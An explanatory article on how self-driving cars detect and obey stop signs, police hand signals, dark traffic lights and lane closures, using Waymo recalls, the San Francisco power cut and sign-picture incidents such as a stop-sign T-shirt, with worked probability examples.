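Suppose a poor detector has a probability of $p = 0.3$ of detecting a real sign on each look and $q = 0.05$ of reporting a false one. With a single look, the car misses 70% of real signs and reports a false one 5% of the time. If it takes ten looks and remembers every sign it detects, it misses a real sign with probability $0.7^{10}$, or 2.8%, and stores a false one with probability $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%. Memory therefore makes misses 25 times rarer but false signs eight times as common.

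With more looks, the car misses fewer signs but stores more false ones. With thirty, it misses about 0.002% of signs and stores a false one on 79% of the stretches that have none. Keeping false signs to 1% of those stretches over ten looks would require a false detection rate of about 0.1% per look, one-fiftieth of the rate in the example.

Developers can soften this trade by requiring more than one detection before the software stores a sign. With the same ten looks, the probabilities become:

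| Detections required | Real sign missed | False sign stored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.8% | 40% |
| 2 | 15% | 8.6% |
| 3 | 38% | 1.2% |

The production cars may already do something like this. The shortest display Wang and colleagues tried lasted one second, long enough for a camera to record many frames.

The best row depends on how much harm each error could do. At a quiet junction, an unnecessary stop delays the car by a few seconds, while missing a stop sign may kill someone, so one or two detections might be enough. On a fast road, where a sudden stop could cause a rear-end collision, a developer would want more detections.

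### When one bush blocks every look

All these figures depend on each look being independent of the one before. That is roughly true when the causes of failure change quickly, as flickering shadows do, but not when a bush hides the sign for the whole approach. The bush makes all ten looks fail, so multiplying their failure rates together understates the chance of missing the sign.

Suppose that a bush completely blocks the sign on a share $b$ of approaches, and that on the rest the looks are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$. Then

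$$P(\text{miss}) = b + (1 - b)(1 - p)^n$$

Only the second term shrinks as the car takes more looks. If $b$ is 10% and $p$ is one third, the average look still succeeds 30% of the time, but after ten looks the car misses 11.6% of signs instead of 2.8%. A hundred looks would only lower that to 10%. In the extreme case, the sign is in plain view on 30% of approaches and invisible on the rest. The average is still 30%, but the car misses 70% of signs whether it looks once or ten times.

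A developer therefore can't take a detector's miss rate on single frames and multiply it across frames to get a tiny probability of missing the sign. A better measure is the share of drives towards a stop sign in which the car stored the sign in time. Even that average can hide a junction where cars regularly miss the sign. If a hedge blocks a sign all summer, every car in the fleet that comes down that road will miss it, unless the map supplies the sign or the car slows enough to see it late in the approach.

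The car stores fewer false signs when errors persist from frame to frame. If the 5% rate of false detections comes from steady errors on 5% of approaches, such as detecting a picture of a sign on a billboard, the car stores a false sign on 5% of approaches rather than 40%. But neither tracking nor requiring two or three detections removes these false signs.

### The Austin crash

On 8 May 2026, police officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection when a driverless Waymo taxi approached. According to the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, which recounts the company's later recall filing, an officer signalled the car to stop and it stopped completely at the line. Cross traffic then passed between the car and the officer. The car news site AutoSpies, recounting the rest of the filing, reports that the intersection looked clear and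 the Waymo moved forward, although the officer had not signalled it to go. It collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a report, probably about the same crash, that Waymo submitted in May to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The day is blanked out, so the match is inferred from the events, which agree closely. At 10:01 a.m. in Austin, Texas, a Waymo travelling west stopped at an intersection where officers were directing traffic, then set off once the cross traffic had cleared. A southbound car entered the intersection at an officer's direction. The Waymo slowed to give way, and the other car's front left made contact with the Waymo's front right. The report lists a speed of 8 miles per hour and no injuries, though both vehicles needed towing.

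The May report doesn't mention that an officer had told the Waymo to stop, so the crash looks like an ordinary misjudgement about when to give way. The car failed to obey an order, which requires a different fix. The report also places the crash within the system's operational design domain, so Waymo can't blame conditions it hadn't designed the car to handle.

At the critical moment, the Waymo had lost sight of the officer behind the cross traffic, and the obstruction hid the other car. The officers standing in the road could presumably see that car better, since one of them had just sent it through. An officer's order is most valuable in this kind of situation, because a driver can learn from it about traffic they can't see. The Waymo relied instead on its own incomplete view of the intersection.

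### The recall

Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA on 19 November 2026, one about hand signals (number 26E087) and one about closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that each covers 4,488 vehicles with the company's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, apparently its whole US fleet.

The Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports Waymo's finding that its driving system did not fully maintain a traffic controller's order while the controller was temporarily hidden. Waymo's public account was gentler, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. The company said that its car had followed an officer's directions, but that the officer "was then temporarily obstructed". That is accurate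 but incomplete, because it makes the obstruction sound like the cause. Such obstructions are routine at this kind of intersection, and the car moved off because of how its software treated this one.

The remedy was a software update that didn't require a workshop visit. AutoSpies reports that Waymo began sending it out in mid-September, and Reuters reports that the company finished on 6 November, thirteen days before it filed the recall. AutoSpies attributes the late filing partly to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how driverless taxis should handle manual traffic control. The first cars received the update more than four months after the crash, and the last received it almost six months after.

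Tiền Phong adds that this was the only collision Waymo had linked to the fault. One low-speed crash in a fleet of thousands suggests that serious consequences were rare. It doesn't show how often the fault occurred, because when a car moves off without permission, the road is usually empty or another driver brakes. A better measure would be the share of hand-directed stops at which the car left before it was released.

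In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan counts losing sight of the officer among a million "what-ifs" that will have to be "encountered and solved as they come". This one was easier to foresee than most, because an officer usually stops one road to let another go, and traffic from that other road often blocks the waiting car's view of the officer.

### When an order should end

The car behaved as if the order lasted only while it could detect the officer. Under a simple alternative rule, an officer's order to stop would stand until someone with authority released the car or there was good evidence that the officer had stopped directing traffic. Losing sight of the officer would not be enough to end the order. On the facts in the filing, a car with this rule would have avoided the crash by staying at the line while the other vehicle crossed.

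Driving cautiously would have been a weaker protection. The Waymo was moving slowly and tried to give way, but the other car came from behind an obstruction and they still collided. A longer timer wouldn't have been reliable either. If the software keeps an order for ten seconds after the officer passes out of view, and a line of trucks blocks the view for fifteen, the order will expire while the officer is still hidden.

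To apply the better rule, the software has to distinguish a blocked view from a clear view of an empty spot. Suppose it assigns a 95% probability, or odds of 19 to 1, to the officer still directing traffic, and it detects an officer in plain view 90% of the time. If it has a clear view of the officer's last position and finds nobody, the odds fall tenfold to 1.9 to 1, or a probability of 66%. A second independent look that also finds nobody lowers the probability to 16%. If a truck blocks the view, the detector will find nobody whether the officer is there or not, so the odds should stay at 19 to 1. Lidar can help by measuring whether something solid stands between the car and that position.

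Even if the car can clearly see that the officer's spot is empty, it shouldn't immediately enter the junction, because the officer may have moved to another corner. If the officer has left, the car has to go back to the ordinary rules, obey any working signals, and give way to traffic already crossing.

The car can also misjudge when the officer has released it, because an officer waving other traffic through makes many gestures. Suppose the software has a 1% chance in each second of misreading one of them as permission to go. Over a one-minute wait, the formula for false signs gives a 45% chance of at least one such error ($1 - 0.99^{60}$). Requiring the same reading for three seconds in a row would cut this below 0.01% if the errors were independent, but they often won't be, because an officer standing at a confusing angle to the car will probably stay there. It would help to check whether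 the officer is facing the car and whether the other cars in its lane have started to move.

A car that moves only when the officer clearly signals to it in particular could wait indefinitely if the officer waves the whole lane through while a bus blocks the camera, or gets into a patrol car and leaves. A driverless taxi stopped at the front of a queue blocks everyone behind it, possibly including an ambulance, and tempts other drivers to swerve around it. Developers have reason to worry about such delays. Waymo's earlier school-bus recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), concerned cars that stopped for a bus and set off again too early, and the filing mentions features designed to avoid holding up buses.

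Moving too soon is the worse error, however, because it can put the car in the path of a vehicle that an officer has just waved through. Waiting too long usually causes a delay, which the car can shorten by asking for help. A timer is still useful if, when it runs out, the car contacts remote assistance instead of driving off. The truck would block the staff's view too, but they could replay the recording from before it arrived, check that an officer had stopped the car, and keep the car at the line until the view cleared.

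## Missing signs, dark signals and closures the map does not show

Memory helps only if the car has detected the sign at least once. If a truck knocked down a stop sign overnight, the car won't detect it by looking again, so it needs some other evidence that a sign belongs there.

### Clues to an absent sign

The most direct clue is the map prior, when it contains a sign that the camera can't find.

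The road layout also provides evidence. A painted stop line stays on the road after the sign has gone, and a side street that ends at a main road usually has to give way to it. The backs of other signs help too, because a stop sign has the same eight-sided outline from behind. If a car approaching a crossroads detects the back of a stop sign on the far side, it should probably stop, because drivers coming the other way have to stop and engineers normally put the same control on opposite approaches. Lazar and colleagues' system already distinguishes the backs of signs from the fronts, but software that then discards the backs loses this evidence.

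Other drivers are a third source of evidence. If cars on the cross street go through without slowing, they probably have priority. But drivers copy each other, so ten cars doing the same thing may be much weaker evidence than ten independent decisions. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) describes a Waymo that pulled over one night in an area blocked by cones. According to the company, other Waymos and several human drivers followed it into the closed road. Six Waymos got stuck, and staff needed up to half an hour to clear them. The line of vehicles ahead of the last car suggested that the road was open, but they were all there because of where one car had pulled over.

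### When the map and the camera disagree

The map and the camera can each contain a stop sign or not, which gives four combinations.

| Map | Camera | Likely explanation | Sensible action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sign | Sign | A real sign | Stop |
| Sign | No sign | Something hides the sign, the detector missed it, it has gone, or the car has misjudged its own position | Slow down early, stop at the mapped line and report the mismatch |
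| No sign | Sign | A new or temporary sign, or a picture of one | Start to slow, and check that the sign is real and applies to the car |
| No sign | No sign | Usually there is no sign, but both may be wrong | Follow the ordinary priority rules, and slow down if the layout suggests a stop |

When a sign appears only on the map, the car shouldn't wait for the camera to confirm it. The map gives the position of the stop line long before the junction comes into view, so the car can brake gently from any distance. That would have solved the problem in Vassilev and colleagues' ambulance tests, where the detectors found the sign too late for the car to stop. The car must know its own position accurately, or it will stop in the wrong place.

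A car should not ignore a sign its camera detects just because the sign is missing from the map. Road crews put up temporary signs because something has changed since the last survey. The car can begin slowing while it checks, since slowing early delays it by a second or two and keeps a full stop possible.

When the map and the camera both show no sign, that is weaker evidence than it seems, because both can be wrong for the same reason. If a hedge hid a stop sign during the survey and has hidden it ever since, the sign will appear in neither. The only remaining evidence may then be a stop line or the back of an octagonal sign.

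Section 11-201 of the Uniform Vehicle Code, a model law on which US states have based their own, bars the authorities from enforcing a rule that depends on a sign if the sign was out of position or not legible enough for an ordinarily observant person to see. Arizona and Texas, where Waymo operates, have nearly identical provisions. A driver who passes a post that has lost its stop sign therefore hasn't committed a stop-sign offence, but must still drive with care and give way under the ordinary rules for junctions without signs.

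The law sets that standard for a driver who doesn't know the road and can go only by what is visible through the windscreen. A car with a map is more like a local driver, because its map shows the stop sign that was on the corner yesterday. Drivers on the cross street may also remember the sign and expect the car to stop.

### The chance that the sign has gone

Suppose that one in 1,000 mapped stop signs has disappeared since the survey, and that the detector misses 5% of the signs that are still there. If the car looks once and finds no sign, there is about a 98% chance that the sign is still there, because the detector misses about 50 signs for every one that has disappeared.

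Out of 100,000 mapped signs, about 100 have gone, and the detector finds nothing at any of those locations. It also misses 5% of the 99,900 signs that remain, or 4,995. Missing signs therefore account for only 100 of the 5,095 failed detections, or about 2%. In the other 98%, the sign is there and the car should stop for it.

More failed looks strengthen the case for removal. If $r$ is the share of mapped signs that have gone, $m$ is the detector's miss rate, and the looks are independent, the probability after $n$ failed looks is

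$$P(\text{gone}) = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)m^n}$$

With $r = 0.001$ and $m = 0.05$, the probability is 2% after one look, 29% after two and 89% after three.

The looks are rarely that independent, since one tree can block them all. Suppose that trees and parked trucks hide the sign throughout 1% of approaches, and that other causes, independent from one look to the next, bring the miss rate on any single look up to the same 5%. After one failed look, the chance that the sign has gone is still 2%, but after three it is 9% instead of 89%. It would still be 9% after a thousand, because more looks can't distinguish a missing sign from a hidden one, and hidden signs are about ten times as common. If blocked views caused all of the misses, the chance would stay at 2% however often the car looked.

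A different kind of evidence can help the car. Lidar can show whether something is blocking the view, as it can with a hidden police officer. Another car in the fleet can look from a different lane or on another day, although a hedge may block its view too.

Even with an 89% chance that the sign has gone, the car should probably stop. Those odds are 8 to 1, so stopping is better if running a real stop sign is more than eight times as bad as stopping unnecessarily. At most city junctions it is far worse than that. On a fast road it is less clear whether the car should stop, but it can at least slow down.

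The calculation also leaves out why the sign is missing. The city may have replaced it with a traffic light, in which case the car should follow the light. If a truck knocked it down, cross traffic still has priority and its drivers expect the car to stop. An empty post looks the same to the camera in both cases. A developer should keep the stop in the map until someone confirms that the city has changed the rule, even when the sign is certainly gone.

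### Finding changes across a whole city

Researchers use the term map-change detection for the general problem of deciding from sensor data whether the stored map still matches the road. Lambert and Hays built a public dataset for it, *Trust, but Verify* (2021), by searching more than nine months of driving data from an autonomous fleet in six North American cities. They concentrated on lane markings and pedestrian crossings rather than signs. Real changes were so rare that they trained their models mostly on maps they had deliberately altered, and they report that these models could also detect real changes.

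Because so few signs go missing, accuracy figures are easy to misread. Suppose a change detector catches 95% of removed signs and raises a false alarm at 5% of the signs that are still there. It would be 95% accurate on a test set with equal numbers of removed and remaining signs. But in a city where one sign in 1,000 is missing, 98% of its alarms would be false. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

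Whether that matters depends on what happens after an alarm. If an analyst checks the recording or sends another car past, fifty false alarms for each real one may be tolerable. If the software automatically deletes the stop from the map, that rate would be dangerous. Deleting a real stop is usually a worse mistake than adding one that doesn't exist, so deletions should require stronger evidence.

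### The San Francisco power cut

Section 21800 of California's Vehicle Code requires drivers to stop at a junction where the traffic lights aren't working and to proceed with caution when it is safe. A self-driving car therefore has to notice when the lights are out, because a dark signal, unlike a missing stop sign, requires it to stop.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, explains that the company's cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but may ask remote assistance to confirm that they should go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused a surge of requests for confirmation, and the backlog left some cars waiting in traffic.

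Waymo gave more detail in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. A car that has asked for confirmation waits until a staff member handles the request, usually promptly. Some signals had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual volume.

A small shortfall in staff can cause such a backlog. If the team can answer 20 requests a minute and the cars send 25, then after half an hour 150 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait seven and a half minutes. If the cars sent 19 a minute, almost none would wait long. This may be why the same procedure worked in smaller outages, as Waymo says it did.

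At a hearing in January, Waymo's representative refused to tell the regulator publicly how many cars had stalled, calling the number a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The number came out at a city hearing on 2 March. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo's data listed 1,593 stoppages in the affected area. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, adds that each lasted at least two minutes.

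SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but a Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 entered the area between noon and 11 p.m. If that is right, the 1,500 must be stoppages, an average of about two per car. With 7,000 crossings, that is roughly one stoppage for every four or five signals crossed. The counts of stoppages and crossings may not cover the same hours and streets, and some cars probably stopped because the traffic around them had, but long waits were still common.

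In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the car by hand. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymos got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. According to The Voice of San Francisco, city staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

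Outside experts disagreed about what kind of failure this was. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that it didn't look like a fault in the cars' software and called it an "operational management failure". The legal scholar Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, focuses more on what the cars did while they waited. He writes that a car arguably belongs in a lower category of automation than Level 4 if it simply pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't. Waymo's filing supports both views. The software behaved as its designers intended, but they had given the car no better option than waiting when an answer didn't come.

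Smith also guessed at the cause before Waymo published its account. The wireless network might have failed, the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or the company might have managed its queue of requests badly. Waymo's explanation fits the last guess best, though a shortage of staff could have produced the same delays. Waymo told the March hearing that it has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. It declined to give the ratio of staff to cars, so outsiders can't work out how close to its limit the team normally runs.

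Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Answering requests in the order they arrive can work poorly then, because a car at the back of the line can't move until the one at the front does.

### Why the cars asked, and what Waymo changed

Requesting confirmation makes sense on an ordinary day. A signal that looks dark to the camera may have lost power, or it may be lit and washed out by low sun. If the car treats a lit signal as a four-way stop, it may stop and then drive through a red light. Waymo doesn't publish its error rates, but made-up rates show the difference an outage makes.

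Suppose that one signal in 1,000 is dark on a normal day, and that the detector mistakes 0.5% of lit signals for dark ones. When the detector reports a dark signal, the chance that the signal really is dark is only 17%, so it makes sense for the car to request help. If a power cut leaves 90% of the signals in the area dark, the same report is right more than 99.9% of the time. Requests for help are then almost pointless, but hundreds of cars are sending them at once.

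Waymo's main change is that it can now tell its whole fleet about a regional outage. Its product director, Chinmay Jain, told the March hearing that cars at dark signals then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". The message works like a temporary map prior and can also go out of date. When power returns street by street, a car that still assumes an outage may be too quick to classify a lit signal as dark. The message should therefore make the car more likely to classify a signal as dark, but it should not override a light the camera detects.

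The company also told the hearing that it had given its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first. Fewer requests and better sorting should help in the next power cut, but they would help less in an emergency where each car faces a different problem, such as an earthquake that leaves debris across hundreds of streets. Remote assistance is a sound fallback for a car that has lost sight of a police officer or can't interpret a junction, if the company has enough staff to respond when many cars need help at once.

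### Closures that were in plain view

A lane closure poses the opposite problem to a missing stop sign. The map shows an open road, so the car has to detect the closure from cones, temporary signs and parked work vehicles, and respect it. Waymo's cars failed to do so at least 24 times in 2026.

In June, thirteen of those failures led to a recall of 3,871 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one Waymo in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a freeway construction zone on 11 April, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made some improvements. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes under construction by driving between the cones that closed them.

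Elliot Slade, who was in a Waymo that drove through a construction zone that month, told CBS News that there were signs, lights and police ahead, "and it sped up" (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). This is one frightened passenger's account, but it matches the filing, which describes the defect as entering construction zones and driving through them at speed.

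A self-driving car may enter a closed lane because it fails to detect the closure, or because its planner rates the alternative as worse. For example, a planner might give each possible path a penalty and pick the path with the lowest. Say staying in lane behind a car that is braking hard has a penalty of 60 points, and entering a closed lane has a penalty of 40. The planner will steer between the cones even if the detector has found every one, so improving the detector would not prevent the error.

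Weak recognition can also affect how the planner weighs hazards. If entering a closed lane carries a penalty of 100 points, the planner will normally keep the car out. But if the software estimates only a 50% chance that the lane is closed and halves the penalty to 50, the car enters the lane to avoid a lesser hazard.

Waymo says in its filing that the Phoenix cars did not recognise the closure signs. It says the Bay Area cars gave too much priority to other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Readers can't tell from that wording how many of the seven cars made each mistake. Waymo presumably has recordings of what its software detected at the time, so it should be able to say.

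| Date (2026) | Cars | What they passed | Failure, as far as Waymo's account allows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Ramp-closure signs | Not recognised |
| 18 May | 7 | Cones | Outweighed by other hazards, not recognised, or both |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Cones, patrol cars or work vehicles | Reportedly not recognised correctly |
| 9 November | 3 | Cones | Not stated |

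Even "not recognised" can describe several failures, each needing a different repair. The detector may have missed the sign, it may have had no class for ramp-closure signs, or it may have read the sign correctly but failed to connect it to the ramp ahead.

Waymo's new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them higher against other hazards, and slow the car when it detected that it might already be inside one. Slowing down helps whatever caused the mistake, because it gives workers more time to get out of the way. Waymo also improved its handling of planned construction, which it could learn about before any car reached the site. It began updating the cars on 16 June and resumed freeway driving from 25 June.

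### The second recall and the freeway ban

Despite the fix, Waymos entered closed freeway lanes 11 more times between 1 October and 9 November. According to Tiền Phong, the first eight incidents involved lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or work vehicles that the cars hadn't correctly recognised. On 6 November, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which it allowed freeway driving, to keep its cars away from such lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes closed by cones, according to Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, a translated Reuters story. A restriction like this works only if the company knows where the closures are, and the cars lacked that information.

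California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The DMV cited three cars that entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame and another that tried to get past highway patrol cars on Interstate 280. It noted that the latest incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for earlier ones in May.

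The patrol cars were running a traffic break. Hogan explains that officers switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, often so that someone can clear debris ahead. This kind of closure moves along the road, and no signs or cones mark it. A driver who has never seen one can still work out what the officers want, but a car that treats the patrol vehicle as a slow obstacle will look for a gap to pass it.

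The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* gives 5 November for the three cars near Burlingame, while Waymo's filing lists three cars on 9 November. These may be two separate groups, or one of the dates may be wrong.

Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other cities too. In its closed-lane recall, filed together with the one that followed the Austin crash, it told regulators that none of the 11 entries had caused a collision or injury. The Straits Times reports that Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy, though Tiền Phong reports that all 4,488 cars had an interim one by 11 November.

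It is hard to tell whether the June update made the cars any better. There were 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. But Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the first period, and its fleet had probably grown by the second. Most importantly, the recall documents don't give the number of closures that the cars passed correctly. Without that number, we can't tell whether the cars failed 11 times in 100 encounters with closed lanes, which would be appalling, or 11 times in 100,000, which would be a rare fault that still needs fixing.

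Fifteen of the 24 incidents happened on three days, with five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. The most likely reason is that cars with the same software met the same closure one after another and made the same mistake. Human drivers are less likely to repeat each other's mistakes in this way because their habits differ.

A fleet can benefit from this if information about the first error reaches the other cars quickly. After one Waymo has driven between cones, the company could close that stretch of road to the others within minutes and reopen it once someone has checked it. That might have prevented most of the seven entries on 18 May, if they happened at one site and some minutes apart.

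Information from outside the fleet could prevent the first entry as well. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes temporary zones that driverless cars may not enter during a public safety incident and must leave if already inside. These zones suit a fire or a police operation, where an official has the authority and a reason to send the message. A road crew that moves its cones 200 metres at night may not tell anyone, so the car still has to recognise the cones and treat them as reason enough to stay out.

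## Pictures of signs on shirts, billboards and trucks

The Waymos that drove between cones did not obey a real closure. A car can also make the opposite mistake and obey a sign that doesn't apply to traffic, such as one on a T-shirt, on a billboard or carried as cargo on a truck.

### The shirt trials

In the spring of 2024, Jason Carr, an electric-bike enthusiast in Arizona who posts videos online, put on a T-shirt with a picture of a stop sign and showed it to passing Waymos. In his first test, he came out from behind parked cars and the Waymo stopped. It drove on when he walked away or hid the shirt, according to Mulach, a journalist at the car site CarExpert. Vezess' Hungarian article *Így lehet nagyon csúnyán átverni az önvezető autókat* (8 April 2024) describes what seems to be the same stunt but places it in Los Angeles.

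Viewers objected that the car might have stopped for a man stepping into traffic. Carr repeated the test from the footpath, and Mulach reports stops in three of four further tests. Carscoops adds that Carr also tried at night, when the cars stopped in some attempts but not in others. Neither account makes clear whether the four tests include the night attempts.

Moving to the footpath weakens the viewers' objection but doesn't remove it. A cautious car may also stop for a person standing at the kerb and facing it, who may be about to cross. If Waymos stop for one such person in ten, three or more stops in four attempts would happen by chance only 0.4% of the time. If they stop for half, the figure is 31%. Carr could have estimated the rate by standing in the same place in a plain shirt, but neither article mentions such a control.

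Twenty attempts would be enough to detect a large effect. If the cars stopped eight times out of ten for the sign and twice out of ten for a plain red shirt, chance alone would produce a gap that big about 2% of the time.

The best evidence that the car responded to the picture is that it drove on when Carr hid the shirt. If he stayed where he was, the sign was the only thing that changed. But a car that stops for someone who doesn't cross will usually move off after a few seconds anyway, so the timing may be a coincidence.

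Carr thinks the car mistook the stop sign he was wearing for one held by a construction worker, a theory Carscoops finds reasonable. This would explain why the car waited, since it should stay put for as long as a worker holds up a stop sign. Waymo says it trains its cars to detect and respond to construction workers with stop signs, in a statement about a different incident quoted in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Driverless Waymo car froze briefly during trip near Downtown Phoenix*.

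Waymo did not immediately respond to Carscoops and doesn't seem to have commented on the shirt since. No one seems to have published a controlled repeat of the trials. Waymo has changed its software many times since 2024, so the trials are weak evidence of how its cars behave today.

In May 2026, residents of a dead-end street in Atlanta put a child's plastic road sign at the entrance to keep out empty Waymos. Eight of the cars got stuck trying to turn around, according to Artvoice's *Waymo Cars Invaded An Atlanta Neighborhood And Residents Fought Back*. The residents had hoped the cars would treat the toy as an obstruction, and perhaps they did, but nothing in the account shows that any car recognised it as a sign.

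Anyone can already stop a robotaxi by standing in front of it. A shirt with a stop sign that the car obeyed would let them do it from the pavement, in a place where drivers behind it have no reason to expect a stop. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, classes the T-shirt trials as a hazard, meaning they caused no harm but plausibly could.

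Vezess raises the worse possibility of someone wearing a shirt that shows a limit of 90 kilometres per hour near a school where the limit is 30. Carr's trials don't show that a car would speed up in response. A developer can guard against this by letting the car slow down for a sign that only the camera has detected, but requiring the map or another source to confirm the sign before the car speeds up.

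### A billboard and a truckload of traffic lights

In a clearer case, with nobody standing at the kerb, Tesla owner Andy Weedman's Model 3 kept braking hard on a stretch of road with no stop sign. After a few drives, he noticed a billboard beside the road. It reminded drivers to stop for school buses and showed a stop sign next to an enormous police officer, according to Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder*. Weedman posted about it on 14 April 2021. In a follow-up video, the car went from 35 miles per hour to a full stop in the middle of the road, according to Futurism.

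The car braked at the same place on several drives, which makes this stronger evidence than the shirt trials, and the billboard is an obvious cause. Weedman was at the wheel and could override the car. Business Insider notes that Tesla's stop-sign feature was still in beta and that owners had to switch it on.

Business Insider also describes a 2020 video in which a Tesla on a 40-mile-per-hour road began to slow for a Burger King sign, then carried on. The detector had mistaken the Burger King sign for a stop sign, and the error went away as the car got closer. Weedman's billboard did show a stop sign, so a closer view would only have raised the detector's confidence.

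In June 2021, another Model 3 driver was travelling at about 80 miles per hour when the car's display showed traffic lights streaming out of the truck ahead. Jalopnik's *Tesla Autopilot Glitch Makes For Something That Looks Like A Pretty Fun Video Game* and Futurism's *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?* report that the truck was carrying three traffic lights, all switched off. The software probably treated traffic lights as stationary, so it fixed each detection to a spot on the road and then detected the same lights again further on.

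The car never braked. Its planner may have ignored the lights because they weren't red, or because there was no junction on the freeway. A car that treats dark signals as four-way stops, as Waymo's does, could stop on a freeway for a truckload of unlit traffic lights if its planner didn't also check for a junction.

### Right about the picture, wrong about the duty

In all of these incidents except the Burger King one, the detector found what it was trained to find, but the planner couldn't determine from the detector's score whether the car had to stop.

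A car can also recognise a sign without acting on it. Supercar Blondie's *Tesla owner puts FSD to the ultimate test by simulating pedestrians* describes an amateur test in which a Tesla displayed yellow "slow down" signs but did not slow for them, even with a child-sized dummy beside one.

Developers have known about such cases since at least 2019, when the head of Waymo's research team showed a cyclist carrying a stop sign in a lecture at MIT and said it was certainly not one the car needed to stop for (Anguelov, in *Taming the Long Tail of Autonomous Driving Challenges*). He also described how Waymo chose recordings for people to label, partly by looking for places where the system was uncertain or inconsistent over time. That method would tend to miss errors made consistently and with high confidence, like the one at Weedman's billboard. Looking for places where the car stopped but no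 human driver does would be a better way to find them.

Filtering out pictures of stop signs is risky because real signs vastly outnumber them. If a fleet's detectors reported 100,000 stop signs and 20 were pictures, a check that caught 95% of pictures and wrongly dismissed 1% of real signs would remove 19 pictures and about 1,000 real signs. If the software dismissed a sign only when two such checks both flagged it as a picture, and their errors were independent, it would remove about 18 pictures and 10 real signs. Even then, running 10 stop signs could do more harm than making 18 unnecessary stops.

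### Checks that could reject a picture

Most real signs differ from most pictures of signs in several ways, but each check based on these differences accepts some pictures as real and would reject some signs that a car must obey.

| Check | Picture or cargo it could let through | Real order it could reject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size and height | A life-size picture at the usual height | A hand-held paddle or a low temporary sign |
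| Attachment to a moving body | A shirt on someone standing still | A paddle, or the stop arm of a school bus |
| Lidar reflectivity | A real sign on a truck | A dirty or snow-covered sign |
| Containment in a larger panel | A shirt | A sign standing in front of a billboard |
| Orientation | A billboard that faces the traffic | A sign that a collision has twisted |
| Lane relevance | A shirt at the kerb | A sign set far back from the road |
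| Agreement with the map | A picture that happens to be near a mapped sign | Any new or temporary sign |

A standard US stop sign is 30 inches (76 centimetres) wide, while one printed on a shirt might be 30 centimetres. In a camera image, the print at 50 metres looks about as wide as a real sign at 125 metres, so the software needs a good distance measurement to tell them apart by size. Lidar provides one, but Lazar and colleagues report that signs more than 100 metres away return only a handful of points. The average precision of their lidar-based detector falls from 0.68 within 50 metres to 0.20 beyond 150 metres. In a city, checking a sign's size at 50 metres may be early enough.

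The stop sign on Weedman's billboard was so large that a size check should have rejected it. The same check would cause problems with workers' paddles, which are smaller than fixed signs and aren't held at a standard height.

A sign on a post stays in one place on the map, so software can recognise some pictures of signs by checking whether they move. At 80 miles per hour, the truck carried its traffic lights 36 metres every second, so comparing their positions half a second apart would have shown that they were cargo. A pedestrian walks only about 1.4 metres in a second, which is harder to separate from measurement error, and Carr could stand still. The software can instead check whether the sign overlaps a detected person. That works for a shirt, but the real sign on a worker's paddle also moves with a person.

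A self-driving car cannot ignore every sign that isn't on a post, because some of those signs apply. Roboflow recounts a 2020 talk in which Tesla's head of AI, Andrej Karpathy, showed stop signs on school buses, on a swinging gate and in a worker's hand, all of which apply only some of the time.

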